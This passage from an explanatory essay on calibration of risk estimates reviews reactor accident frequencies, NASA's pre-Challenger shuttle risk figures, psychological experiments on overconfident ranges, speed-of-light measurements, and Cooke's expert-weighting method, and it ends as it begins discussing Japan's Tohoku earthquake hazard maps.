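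The plants had changed, so this doesn't mean that the old range missed the true value. Peach Bottom's owners had modified it to vent the containment if long-term cooling was lost and to deal better with a failed shutdown, the two problems that had produced 96 percent of the plant's original estimate. But new calculations showed that a failed shutdown would produce less power than analysts had thought, so part of the reduction was a correction to the old estimate. At Surry, the analysts included a kind of pump-seal failure that raised the estimated frequency of small leaks tenfold, but modifications to the plant more than offset the increase.

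The ratios in the last column are harder to reconcile with the Lewis panel's criticism. The panel had called the factor of 5 greatly understated, yet the later analysts arrived at upper factors of 5.6 and 6.8. The original range may have been better than the panel thought, or both studies may have left out the same things. If they did, their agreement doesn't show that either range was wide enough. The review committee listed several omissions in NUREG-1150, including accidents that begin while a reactor is shut down, sabotage, and the quality of a plant's management. It also found the treatment of wrong actions by operators incomplete, the same weakness that Three Mile Island had exposed.

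### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the problem of pooling

The worldwide record includes more accidents. One reactor melted down at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and three melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. By then, commercial reactors worldwide had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years. That is a rate of about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years if Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima count as one accident each, or about one per 3,000 if the five reactors are counted separately. If the reactor study's median were right, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would have been about 4 percent. At the top of the study's range, the expected number would have been nearly four.

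Analysts disagree about whether these reactors belong in one sample. Chernobyl was a graphite-moderated Soviet design without a Western-style containment building, and the reactor study covered only American water-cooled reactors. The three Fukushima reactors failed after the same tsunami, which was higher than the plant's defences allowed for, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. Basin and colleagues had raised similar objections to pooling American plants, because the plants differed in design and training and their owners made changes after each serious incident. American reactors have added more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt, but much of that experience comes from plants made safer partly in response to the accident.

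The alternative is to exclude accidents that no longer seem relevant. In 1983, Minogue left out Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, assuming that the repairs made after those events had worked. He then found the precursor results "not inconsistent" with the published risk assessments. Excluding these accidents may be reasonable when estimating the risk of the repaired plants, but it is a poor way to test an earlier forecast. Owners and regulators try to fix the cause of every serious accident, so an analyst could exclude each one in turn.

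## Why did NASA managers and engineers differ a thousandfold on the risk of losing a shuttle?

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the shuttle program's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. In it he described "enormous differences of opinion" about the risk of losing a shuttle and its crew. Working engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA managers estimated it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, Feynman wrote, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

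Rasmussen's team had stated a range for the risk of a core melt, but NASA's managers gave only a single figure for the risk of losing a shuttle. They also ignored a strong sign of uncertainty, a thousandfold disagreement with people who knew the vehicle well. Suppose someone had treated the two groups' figures as the ends of a 90% range and assumed a lognormal distribution. The Lewis panel had criticized this way of combining two answers, and it gives the managers' figure more weight than it deserved, but the mean would still have been about 1 in 350, nearly 300 times the managers' figure.

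### Where 1 in 100,000 came from

NASA did not normally calculate the probability of losing a shuttle. Boyer's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (2018) recounts that the agency abandoned such calculations after an alarming estimate for the Apollo moon program and resumed them only after Challenger. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) describes how engineers instead listed the ways each part could fail and the worst result of each failure. Parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle went on a list of critical items. NASA policy prohibited flying with such items, so managers had to approve a waiver for each one, with a written justification. This process identified possible failures without estimating how often they would happen.

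NASA needed numerical risk estimates because it planned to use the shuttle to launch Galileo, a plutonium-powered Jupiter probe, and a presidential directive required a safety review before any launch of nuclear material. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989), an investigation by an engineering magazine, traces the conflicting estimates to this review. In 1985, analysts at NASA's Johnson Space Center went through worksheets of possible failures and used their judgment to assign each a probability level. They assigned level 2 to a fracture in a booster's casing or joints, a failure similar to the one that destroyed Challenger. A separate table described level 2 as "remote" and set it equal to 1 in 100,000.

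Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a congressional committee that he still put the risk at 1 in 100,000 and that this was NASA's "design objective." But having an objective isn't evidence that the designers achieved it.

It is also unclear how much of the shuttle the figure covered. The worksheet applied it to one kind of booster failure, but Feynman found managers claiming 1 in 100,000 for the main engines as well. If the boosters and engines each contributed that much risk, the total would be 1 in 50,000 before counting any other part. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that Bryan O'Connor, who later directed shuttle operations, gave NASA's pre-accident estimate as 1 in 10,000. By that estimate, managers and engineers differed by a factor of 100.

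The engineers also disagreed with one another. Feynman collected several estimates of the risk of main engine failure. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, put it at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. The Rocketdyne estimate was closer to that of NASA's managers than to the consultant's.

Feynman made his own rough estimate of the risk of engine failure from test data. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 times in the first half of that period and 3 times in the second. He guessed that there would be at least one more unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission uses each engine for about 500 seconds, so his guess implied at least 1 failure in 500 engine flights. Known faults that NASA had not yet fixed would add to the risk.

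Feynman suggested that the managers may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to reassure the government so that it would keep funding NASA, or may have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. *IEEE Spectrum* found support for the first explanation. NASA had promoted the shuttle as a kind of airliner in its early years, when the president and Congress were skeptical of the whole program. Adelbert Tischler, a retired NASA director, said that some people there "began to confuse desire with reality" and assessed risk by what they thought would be acceptable.

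### The record of earlier rockets

The record of past launches provided better evidence. The range safety officer, who protected the public during launches, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Because new designs fail more often, Feynman suggested 1 in 50 for a mature rocket. He thought special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two boosters, so even a rate of 1 in 100 for each would mean losing 1 flight in 50 to booster failure alone, twice the engineers' figure for the whole vehicle.

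Two groups of consultants had looked at similar data before the accident. The first, the J. H. Wiggins Company, published its study between 1979 and 1982 and found that earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between 1 time in 59 and 1 time in 34. According to IEEE Spectrum, the committee overseeing the contract judged this too pessimistic because some of the motors were 10 to 20 years old. It told the company to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each booster, and to consider 1 in 10,000 as an alternative because of improvements made for carrying crews. The study put the overall risk of losing a shuttle during launch at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. That range depended heavily on the committee's two booster figures, which it had not derived from data.

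Robert Weatherwax and William Colglazier reviewed this work in 1983 for the Air Force Weapons Laboratory. They objected that the Wiggins study had presented the launch data and then disregarded it, apparently on the sponsor's instructions and with "no quantitative justification at all." Their own analysis suggested a booster failure rate of around 1 in 100. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) lists Weatherwax's estimate of the risk of losing the crew as 1 in 35. The two figures are compatible if the first is for a single booster, since two boosters would give 1 in 50 and the rest of the shuttle would add to that.

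NASA relied on engineering judgment instead of the launch record and the Air Force study. Its 1985 analysts argued that ordinary failure rates were too pessimistic for crewed spacecraft, which had to meet stricter quality requirements, and that verifying a very low rate would take an impractical number of tests. Feynman pointed out that they were inconsistent in rejecting the history of rockets while appealing to the history of crewed flight. According to *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001), NASA also required analysts on these early studies to use its own experts' opinions. Those experts put the risk of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000 per flight without any formal analysis.

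NASA may still have been right that its boosters were better than average. Over the whole program, only 1 failed in 270 booster flights. The chance of at most one failure would have been about 3 percent if the true rate were 1 in 50, and about 25 percent if it were 1 in 100. But 220 of those flights came after NASA had redesigned the joint that failed on Challenger, so they are weak evidence about the boosters it was flying in 1985. The full record also suggests an improvement on older rockets of perhaps a factor of five, far less than the factor of 2,000 between 1 in 50 and 1 in 100,000.

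An appendix to the 1988 review, published by the National Academies, shows how analysts could have allowed for better design without discarding the data. It started from a failure rate of 1 in 50 per booster and compared the shuttle's joints with those of earlier rockets. The second O-ring in each joint was a reason to lower the rate, but the shape of the insulation was a reason to raise it.

### How successful flights loosened the criteria

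NASA's managers treated each safe flight as evidence that the risks taken on it were acceptable. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, but on several flights hot gas had eaten into them or leaked past them. On one of those flights, the erosion was a third of a radius deep. In a test, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it a full radius deep, so before Challenger's last launch, officials claimed "a safety factor of three."

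Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge is still standing, but it has no safety factor, because the designers didn't expect any cracks and don't know what will happen next time. NASA's mathematical model of the erosion was a curve fitted to data, and some of the data points were twice as high as the curve and some half as high. That uncertainty alone made it quite possible that erosion would be twice as deep as predicted, which would have taken it from a third of the failure depth to two thirds. The strength of the gas jet was also uncertain, because it depended on unpredictable holes in the putty protecting the joint. A range for the depth of erosion would have shown how little of the supposed margin was left.

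The certification of turbine blades in the main engines followed the same pattern. The original rule allowed a part to run for a given time only if two samples had each run for twice as long without failing. Engineers then found cracks in some blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA removed the safety factor of two by setting the limit for all the blades at 1,375 seconds, when cracks had already appeared. Later tests found cracks at 1,150 seconds. NASA then argued that a crack didn't count as a failure unless the blade broke.

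Feynman found no such decline in the testing of the shuttle's flight software. A separate group of programmers tried to find faults in each new version before it flew, and treated any fault as serious. But James Orr's *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015) reports that the software still contained more than 300 undetected errors when Challenger flew, which programmers found over the next 25 years. A few of those found soon after the accident could have killed a crew.

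### Updating on one loss in 25 flights

If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was

1 − 0.99²⁵ = 22 percent

If the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in the first 25 flights was about 22 percent. At the managers' 1 in 100,000, it was 0.025 percent. The loss of Challenger on the 25th flight was therefore about 900 times as likely under the engineers' figure. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so someone who had been 99 percent sure of the managers' figure, and had given the other 1 percent to the engineers', should have become about 90 percent sure of the engineers'. If the managers' estimate was really 1 in 10,000, as O'Connor said, the ratio falls to about 90 to 1, which is still strong evidence.

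The 24 safe flights before the accident provided almost no evidence for the managers' estimate over the engineers'. The chance of 24 safe flights was 79 percent if the risk per flight was 1 in 100 and nearly 100 percent if it was 1 in 100,000, so the flights favored the lower figure by less than 1.3 to 1. Damaged O-rings were more informative. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite an analysis showing that anyone who had applied Bayes' theorem to the shuttle's near misses before Challenger could have estimated a much higher risk.

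However, the accident did not show that the engineers were right. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of a loss within 25 flights would have been 93 percent, but the chance of completing the first 24 safely would have been only 8 percent. The probability that the first loss would come on the 25th flight is about 0.8 percent whether the risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in 100, so the timing of the accident does not favor either figure.

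### Estimates after Challenger

After the accident, NASA began calculating the risk and stating ranges for it. Another appendix to the National Academies' 1988 review recommended expressing the risk of losing a shuttle as a probability curve, since nobody knew its value. The table combines figures from *IEEE Spectrum*, Paté-Cornell and Dillon, Benjamin and colleagues, and *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues.

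| Year | Part of the flight | Estimated risk of loss | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Launch to release of payload | 1 in 78 | a factor of 2 |
| 1995 | Whole mission | 1 in 131 | 1 in 230 to 1 in 76 |
| 2006 | Whole mission | 1 in 67 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 45 |
| 2009 | Whole mission | 1 in 85 | 1 in 123 to 1 in 59 |

Statisticians combined the shuttle's record with that of five military rocket programs and estimated the risk from the boosters alone at 1 in 60 for the 1989 Galileo launch, with a 90% range from 1 in 578 to 1 in 21. They applied several methods to the same data and got similar central estimates but ranges of very different widths, so the width of a range can depend on the analyst's choice of method.

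NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39 percent. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, the chance would have been about 1 in a million.

Hamlin and colleagues wrote that their 2009 estimate "highly agrees with flight history," which then stood at 2 losses in 129 flights. That agreement is weak evidence for the model, because the analysts built it after both accidents and already knew the record. The stated range is also very narrow, with an error factor of about 1.4, compared with 5 for the reactor study. Two losses in 135 flights, taken alone, give a standard 90 percent confidence interval from about 1 in 380 to 1 in 22. Data on individual parts can justify a narrower range, but only if the model that combines them is sound and complete.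 The 2009 model left out spacewalks and work on the ground. Only six more flights followed the 129 that the analysts had counted, too few to test the estimate well.

Earlier estimates had moved in the wrong direction. Benjamin and colleagues' chart includes a more limited assessment from 1998 that put the risk at 1 in 234, a third of the 1988 figure. Less than five years later, foam insulation from the external fuel tank punctured the front edge of one of Columbia's wings during launch, and hot gas entered through the hole and destroyed the shuttle when it returned to the atmosphere. In 2001, Paté-Cornell and Dillon had given foam striking the heat-resistant tiles as an example of how a failure in one part of the shuttle could damage another. They wrote that analysts needed to look at the whole vehicle to find such links.

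### NASA's view in hindsight

In 2011, NASA estimated what the risk had been on each of the shuttle's earlier flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, took the current risk model, which used 30 years of flight experience, and adjusted it to match the shuttle's design at important points in its history. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, summarizes *Florida Today*'s report of the results, which put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, including Challenger's last, and 1 in 90 by 2011. The published paper gives a slightly lower risk for the first flight, 1 in 12.

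By this estimate, even the engineers' figure was about ten times too low. If they had given it an error factor of 5, as the reactor study did, the upper end of their range would have been 1 in 20, still below the estimated risk. Although safe flights had reassured managers, the risk barely changed over the first 25 flights because, as Hamlin explains, NASA had not addressed its main causes.

These figures may be too high, since analysts who know how two shuttles were lost will naturally assign high probabilities to those two failures. The early estimates imply an average of 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, and NASA lost one. The chance of one loss or none would have been about 25 percent, so the record neither contradicts nor confirms the estimates. The early estimates also make the 1988 assessment look overconfident. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger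 cut the risk by about 40 percent, which would bring 1 in 10 down to about 1 in 17. The 1988 assessment's range, a factor of 2 around 1 in 78, reaches only 1 in 39. Part of that gap arises because the assessment did not cover the return to Earth.

John Shannon, the shuttle program manager in 2011, said of the early risk that "there was no way to know at the time." Benjamin and colleagues tried to work out how much of that risk analysts could have known about. They reran the retrospective estimate as if neither accident had happened, and concluded that the risk before Challenger was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found then. (NASA is interested in using such ratios to set an allowance for unknown risks.) Dividing the retrospective estimate of 1 in 10 by five gives 1 in 50. That is higher than the engineers' figure, 2,000 times the managers', and somewhat below the 1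 in 35 attributed to Weatherwax.

Even 1 in 50 may be lower than the risk NASA could have estimated at the time. To remove the effect of hindsight, Benjamin and colleagues replaced the risk of a booster failure with its modern value, which reflects the redesigned joint. But engineers had seen the old joint's seals erode on flight after flight before 1986, so an analyst who took that damage seriously would have had good reason to assign the joint a higher risk.

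## How often do experts' ranges contain the true value?

The reactor and shuttle analysts produced only a few ranges, and there were even fewer accidents to compare with them. Psychologists use a simpler test, asking people for many ranges on questions with known answers and counting how many contain the answer. Researchers can do the same with specialists' old measurements and forecasts.

### The standard experiment

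In 1969, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa ran an experiment that many later researchers copied. Their subjects were students in Harvard Business School courses who knew the basics of decision analysis. For each of ten quantities, every student gave a median, the 25th and 75th percentiles, and a low and a high extreme. Alpert and Raiffa defined the extremes differently for each of four groups, and Lichtenstein and colleagues tabulated the results.

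| Extremes the students gave | Surprise rate if well calibrated | Actual surprise rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1st and 99th percentiles | 2% | 46% |
| 0.1st and 99.9th percentiles | 0.2% | 40% |
| Minimum and maximum possible values | 0% | 47% |
| "Astonishingly" low and high values | not defined | 38% |

When students were asked for ranges that would miss the true value 1 time in 500, their ranges missed it 2 times in 5. That was only slightly less often than for students asked for ranges that would miss 1 time in 50. The stated probability seems to have had little effect on how wide students made their ranges.

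The students' 50% ranges were also too narrow. In later groups, they contained the answer only 33 percent of the time before any training. Alpert and Raiffa also fitted a smooth curve to a few students' three middle values and took the extremes from the curve, but the answers fell outside these extremes just as often. Difficulty imagining extreme values therefore doesn't fully explain why the students' ranges were too narrow.

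Other laboratory studies found the same error. *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (US Climate Change Science Program, 2008) reproduces a table of studies in which 5 to 50 percent of true values fell outside the ranges people gave, when only 2 percent should have.

Some of that variation comes from the choice of questions. When many students answer the same ten questions, one misleading question can produce dozens of misses. Two of Alpert and Raiffa's questions were about the students' own group, such as what share of them preferred bourbon to Scotch, and the surprise rate on questions of this type was only 17 percent. Alpert and Raiffa thought that telling people to widen their ranges wasn't enough because there is "a lot of variation from question to question and from individual to ..." (quoted in Gelman 2025, *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability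 ranges*).

### Physicists and the speed of light

Students answering trivia questions may be a poor guide to specialists in their own field. Physicists publish a standard deviation with each measurement, and later, more precise measurements show whether it was large enough. Henrion and Fischhoff counted a new value as a surprise if it was more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old one, which should happen about 2 percent of the time. For 306 estimates of subatomic particle properties, the surprise rate was 7 percent. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, it ranged from 7 to 57 percent, with a median of 14 percent. The physicists did much better than Alpert and Raiffa's students, but they still had several times as many surprises as expected.

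Measurements of the speed of light show how this can happen. The table uses figures from Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar*, a philosophical study of precision in measurement, and compares each value with the modern one, 299,792.458 kilometers per second. The 90% ranges assume a bell curve and are approximate, because some of the physicists may have meant something other than a standard deviation by their stated error.

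| Source | Value and stated error (km/s) | Error in standard deviations | Modern value inside 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 | 3.1 | no |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 | 1.4 | yes |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 | 2.1 | no |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 | 1.2 | yes |
| Birge's recommended value, 1942 | 299,776 ± 4 | 4.1 | no |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 ± 9 | 0.1 | yes |
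| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 ± 2 | 1.8 | no |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | 0.0 | yes |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | 1.0 | yes |

The first four measurements were all too low, by between 16 and 22 kilometers per second. Two of them had ranges that contained the modern value, so individually they don't look especially bad. The worst miss was the standard value that Raymond Birge recommended after reviewing the existing measurements. His stated error was smaller than that of any earlier measurement in the table. An average of the four measurements, weighted by their stated precision, would have an uncertainty of about 4.6 kilometers per second if their errors were independent. The average is actually off by about 19 kilometers per second, because averaging can't remove an error that all the measurements share.

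Birge later pointed out that eight results, from six investigators using four methods, had agreed with one another twice as well as their stated errors implied. He suspected that experimenters stopped looking for faults in their equipment once they got a result close to the accepted value. Isaac notes that Birge had contributed to the problem by splitting the 1935 data into "good" and "bad" observations and basing the error of 6 on the good ones. All the data together give a standard deviation of about 13, which would have put the modern value inside the 90% range.

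The error ranges on physicists' recommended values are supposed to allow for every source of error, including faults in the apparatus. CCSP reports that for about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the range for the speed of light did not include the modern value. The correction came partly from engineers outside the group of physicists measuring it. While using radar to guide British bombers during the Second World War, they found that the official speed produced consistent errors in distance, and that a higher speed mostly removed them.

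### Forecasters who did well, and some who didn't

Weather forecasters are the best-known exception. In two experiments, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler asked forecasters for percentiles of the next day's high temperature. Their 75% ranges should have missed 25% of the time, and they missed 27% of 132 outcomes in the first experiment and 21% of 432 in the second. The second group's ranges may have been slightly too wide, although the 4-point difference could also be chance.

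Forecasters find out the next day how they did and make the same kind of judgment hundreds of times a year. Lichtenstein and colleagues thought this might explain the forecasters' success, but special instructions may also have helped, as may forecasting a quantity that is easy to predict a day ahead.

Carl-Axel Staël von Holstein had 28 participants forecast temperatures up to five days ahead and total rainfall over five days. Lichtenstein and colleagues estimated from his results that 98% ranges would have missed about 30 percent of the time. A quarter of the outcomes fell below the forecasts' 7th percentile, more than three times the expected share, and a quarter fell above the 79th percentile, only slightly more than expected. The forecasts therefore tended to be too high as well as too narrow.

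Graduate students who played a production-scheduling game also gave less reliable ranges the further ahead they predicted. The true value fell outside their ranges 7 percent of the time for events one simulated day away, 24 percent at two days and 32 percent at three, against a target of 2 percent. They did not improve over the 17 days of the game. An expert who predicted attendance at 175 film showings over more than a year learned the result each time, but improved only in the first few days. The expert's 50% ranges contained the true figure 37 percent of the time.

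People can also make their ranges too wide when they know a subject well. Gordon Pitz asked for ranges that should have contained the answer a third of the time. They contained it 23 percent of the time for the populations of countries, 27 percent for the heights of famous buildings, and 47 percent for the ages of famous people. Widening all three sets by the same factor would have made the ranges for ages even more poorly calibrated.

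### Why people make their ranges too narrow

One explanation is anchoring, the tendency to start from a number and adjust too little. CCSP describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel landed on 10 and 45 percent when it landed on 65. The correct answer was 35 percent. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

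This experiment shows that an irrelevant number can shift an estimate, but that doesn't explain why ranges are too narrow. Anchoring can explain narrow ranges only if people anchor on their own best guess and move too little from it in either direction. Pitz suggested something similar after offering six people bets based on their own ranges. They preferred to bet that the answer was in the middle third, even though their ranges were so narrow that they should have preferred the outer thirds.

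Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, provide some evidence against the simplest form of this theory. They asked 44 people for a best guess and then for a likely error on either side. The resulting ranges contained the answer 45 percent of the time. Another 43 people gave a 95% range without a best guess, and their ranges contained the answer 43 percent of the time. The second group may still have started from a guess they didn't write down.

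Peter Juslin and colleagues propose that people judge a quantity from the few similar cases they can remember, and assume that the whole population varies as little as those cases do. Suppose someone remembers four cases, drawn at random, and uses the lowest and highest as the ends of a range. A fifth random case is equally likely to rank anywhere among the five, so it will be the lowest or the highest 2 times in 5, and the range will contain it only 60 percent of the time. For the range to contain a new case 95 percent of the time, the person would need to remember 39 cases.

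If this explanation is right, people should do better when someone else chooses the values and they only supply the probabilities. The share of remembered cases above a given value is right on average even in a small sample, but the extremes of a small sample are usually too close together. David Seaver, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards tested both formats. People who supplied the ends of 98% ranges had a surprise rate of 34%. People who answered questions such as "What is the probability that the population of Canada in 1973 exceeded 25 million?" had a surprise rate of 5%. But the values in the questions may have helped the second group by indicating the right order of magnitude.

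Limited memory can't fully explain why people's ranges are too narrow. In a study by Thomas Brown, people forecast 14 quantities with extensive historical data in front of them, such as eight years of quarterly consumer prices. Their 98% ranges missed the true value 42% of the time. For 11 of the 14 quantities, a range from the lowest to the highest past value would have contained the true value every time.

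Yaniv and Foster argue that people also give narrow ranges because listeners want useful answers. In an earlier study, they showed people two estimates of the number of UN member countries in 1987, 140–150 and 50–300, and told them the true number was 159. Ninety percent preferred the first estimate, although only the second contained the true number. A forecaster who gives a narrow range seems informative immediately, while any penalty for being wrong comes later.

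Their experiments on producing ranges fit this account. One group answered as if a friend had asked casually, choosing from scales marked in units such as decades or centuries. This group's ranges contained the true value 46% of the time, excluding answers that covered an entire scale. The group explicitly told to give 95% ranges did no better, and its ranges were not significantly wider, as if it too had answered the casual question. All the participants were students or other lay people, so the experiments don't show how much this pressure affects professional analysts.

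The size of the misses is as worrying as their number. To reach 95 percent coverage, the median person in the 95% group would have had to make every range 17 times wider, and even the best person 5 times wider. If the errors had followed a bell curve, making the ranges about 3.5 times wider would have raised coverage from 43 to 95 percent. The actual factors were larger because a few errors were enormous. In 5.5 percent of cases, the true value was more than ten range-widths from the middle of the range.

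The ranges were still informative, because wider ranges generally went with larger errors (the correlation within individuals was 0.76). People had a fair idea of which questions they knew least about, but they did not make any of their ranges wide enough.

### What reduces the error?

Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed several attempts to improve ranges. In each row below, 2 percent is the right surprise rate.

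| Change | Surprise rate without it | Surprise rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback after ten questions, two of Alpert and Raiffa's groups | 39% | 23% |
| Feedback after ten questions, another of their groups | 21% | 9% |
| Feedback over four sessions | 39% | 12% |
| Feedback over five sessions | 32% | 20% |
| Feedback over six sessions | 46% | 24% |
| Probabilities for given values instead of the ends of a range | 34% | 5% |
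| Middle percentiles before extremes, instead of after | 16% | 8% |

All of these changes reduced the rate of surprises, but none brought it down to 2 percent. Feedback typically removed between a third and two thirds of the surprises. Changing the question format had the largest effect, but that result comes from fewer than ten people in each group.

Some other attempts to reduce overconfidence failed. Two experimenters urged 37 graduate students to check that their 50% ranges covered half the probability. Most of those who checked made their ranges narrower, and 47% of the correct answers fell outside the students' 98% ranges. In another study, offering course credit for good performance made no difference.

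The benefits of feedback can also be narrow. *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested people who made 200 probability judgments in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after each session. Almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

Asking several experts helps if their errors differ, but the result depends on how the analyst combines their answers. Suppose three experts give 90% ranges of 10–20, 18–28 and 26–36. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends separately gives 18–28, which is no wider than any one expert's range even though the experts disagree. If the analyst instead treats each range as a bell curve and averages the probabilities, the disagreement widens the combined 90% range to about 12–34. Neither method corrects an error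 that all the experts share, like the one in the early measurements of the speed of light.

### Weighting experts by their record

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. An analyst asks each expert for percentiles for the unknown quantities and for the answers to some calibration questions from the same field. The analyst knows these answers, or will soon, but the experts do not.

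Suppose there are 20 calibration questions and each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. On average, a well-calibrated expert would have 1 answer below the 5th percentile, 9 between the 5th and the median, 9 between the median and the 95th, and 1 above it. The analyst measures how far the actual pattern departs from this one by calculating

D = 2 × 20 × Σ s ln(s / p)

where s is the share of answers that fell in each of the four intervals and p is the share that should have, which is 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value of D at least this large by chance. Analysts approximate it with a chi-square distribution, here with three degrees of freedom. The experts below are invented.

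| Expert | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Coverage | D | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 85% | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Y | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 55% | 16.4 | 0.0009 |
| Z | 0 | 3 | 15 | 2 | 90% | 11.5 | 0.009 |

Y is overconfident. Z has perfect coverage but a very low score, because 17 of the 20 answers were above Z's median. The score therefore penalizes overconfidence and also bias, which coverage doesn't measure. It is less sensitive to ranges that are too wide. An expert whose ranges contained all 20 answers, with 10 above the median and 10 below, would score 0.24, because a well-calibrated expert would often get a similar result.

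A second score rewards experts for being informative. For each question, the analyst chooses a background interval wide enough to include all the plausible answers, and measures how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than an even spread across that interval. If the interval is 0 to 100 and Y gives percentiles of 40, 50 and 60, the score is

0.1 × ln(0.05 / 0.4) + 0.9 × ln(0.45 / 0.1) = 1.15

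If X gives 20, 50 and 80, the same calculation yields an informativeness score of 0.23. Cooke's method multiplies each expert's calibration and informativeness scores to get their weight. If these informativeness scores are typical of X and Y, Y is five times as informative, but X still gets more than 99 percent of their combined weight. Analysts can also set a minimum calibration score and give experts below it no weight.

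To find out whether the weights help, an analyst has to test the combined forecast on questions that were not used to set them. Otherwise the test favors experts who happened to do well on the questions used for weighting. Splitting 20 questions into two groups leaves few for either setting the weights or testing the forecast, and a single unusual answer can change the weights considerably.

### From measurable quantities to rare catastrophes

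Almost all these tests involve measurable quantities, such as a temperature, a population or the speed of light. Researchers can't check a range for the probability of a reactor accident this way, because nobody observes the probability itself.

The questions about students' preferences are closer to risk estimates, because they ask for a proportion. But those proportions were large, and the students could guess at them from knowing one another. A 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, which CCSP summarizes, asked about rarer events. The researchers told well-educated Americans that 50,000 people a year died in motor vehicle accidents and asked how many died from other causes. People underestimated the most common causes by a factor of about 10 and overestimated the rarest by a factor of about 100. Another group, told instead that about 1,000 people a year died from electrocution,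 gave lower estimates for every cause. The study shows that judgments of small frequencies can be badly biased, but it doesn't show how wide an expert's range should be, because it collected single estimates from people without special knowledge.

There are reasons to expect ranges for rare catastrophes to be at least as overconfident as those in the experiments. A weather forecaster learns the outcome the next day, while a reactor analyst may retire before there is an accident to learn from. An analyst who states a narrow range may also never face consequences for it. But the surprise rates from these experiments don't automatically apply to catastrophic risks. Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that anyone who uses an expert's past performance to correct new judgments must be confident that the new questions are about as difficult as the old ones.

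## Why did Japan's hazard maps leave out an earthquake as large as Tohoku?

The Pacific plate slides beneath Japan along the Japan Trench, off Tohoku, the northeastern part of the country's main island. Government seismologists had divided the trench into segments and estimated the largest earthquake for each, mostly between magnitude 7 and 8. On March 11, 2011, five segments broke together in an earthquake of magnitude 9.0 or 9.1. The earthquake and its tsunami killed about 19,000 people, and the tsunami caused the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi. The seismologists' assessment had an upper limit on magnitude, so any range calculated from it had to stop there too. This error differs slightly from that of the students and physicists, who made their ranges too narrow.

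### How seismologists build a hazard map

A hazard map shows how strongly the ground is likely to shake at each place over a period such as 30 or 50 years. The usual method, probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, adds up the contributions of every earthquake the analyst considers possible. The analyst lists the faults or fault segments that could shake a place and chooses a maximum magnitude for each.

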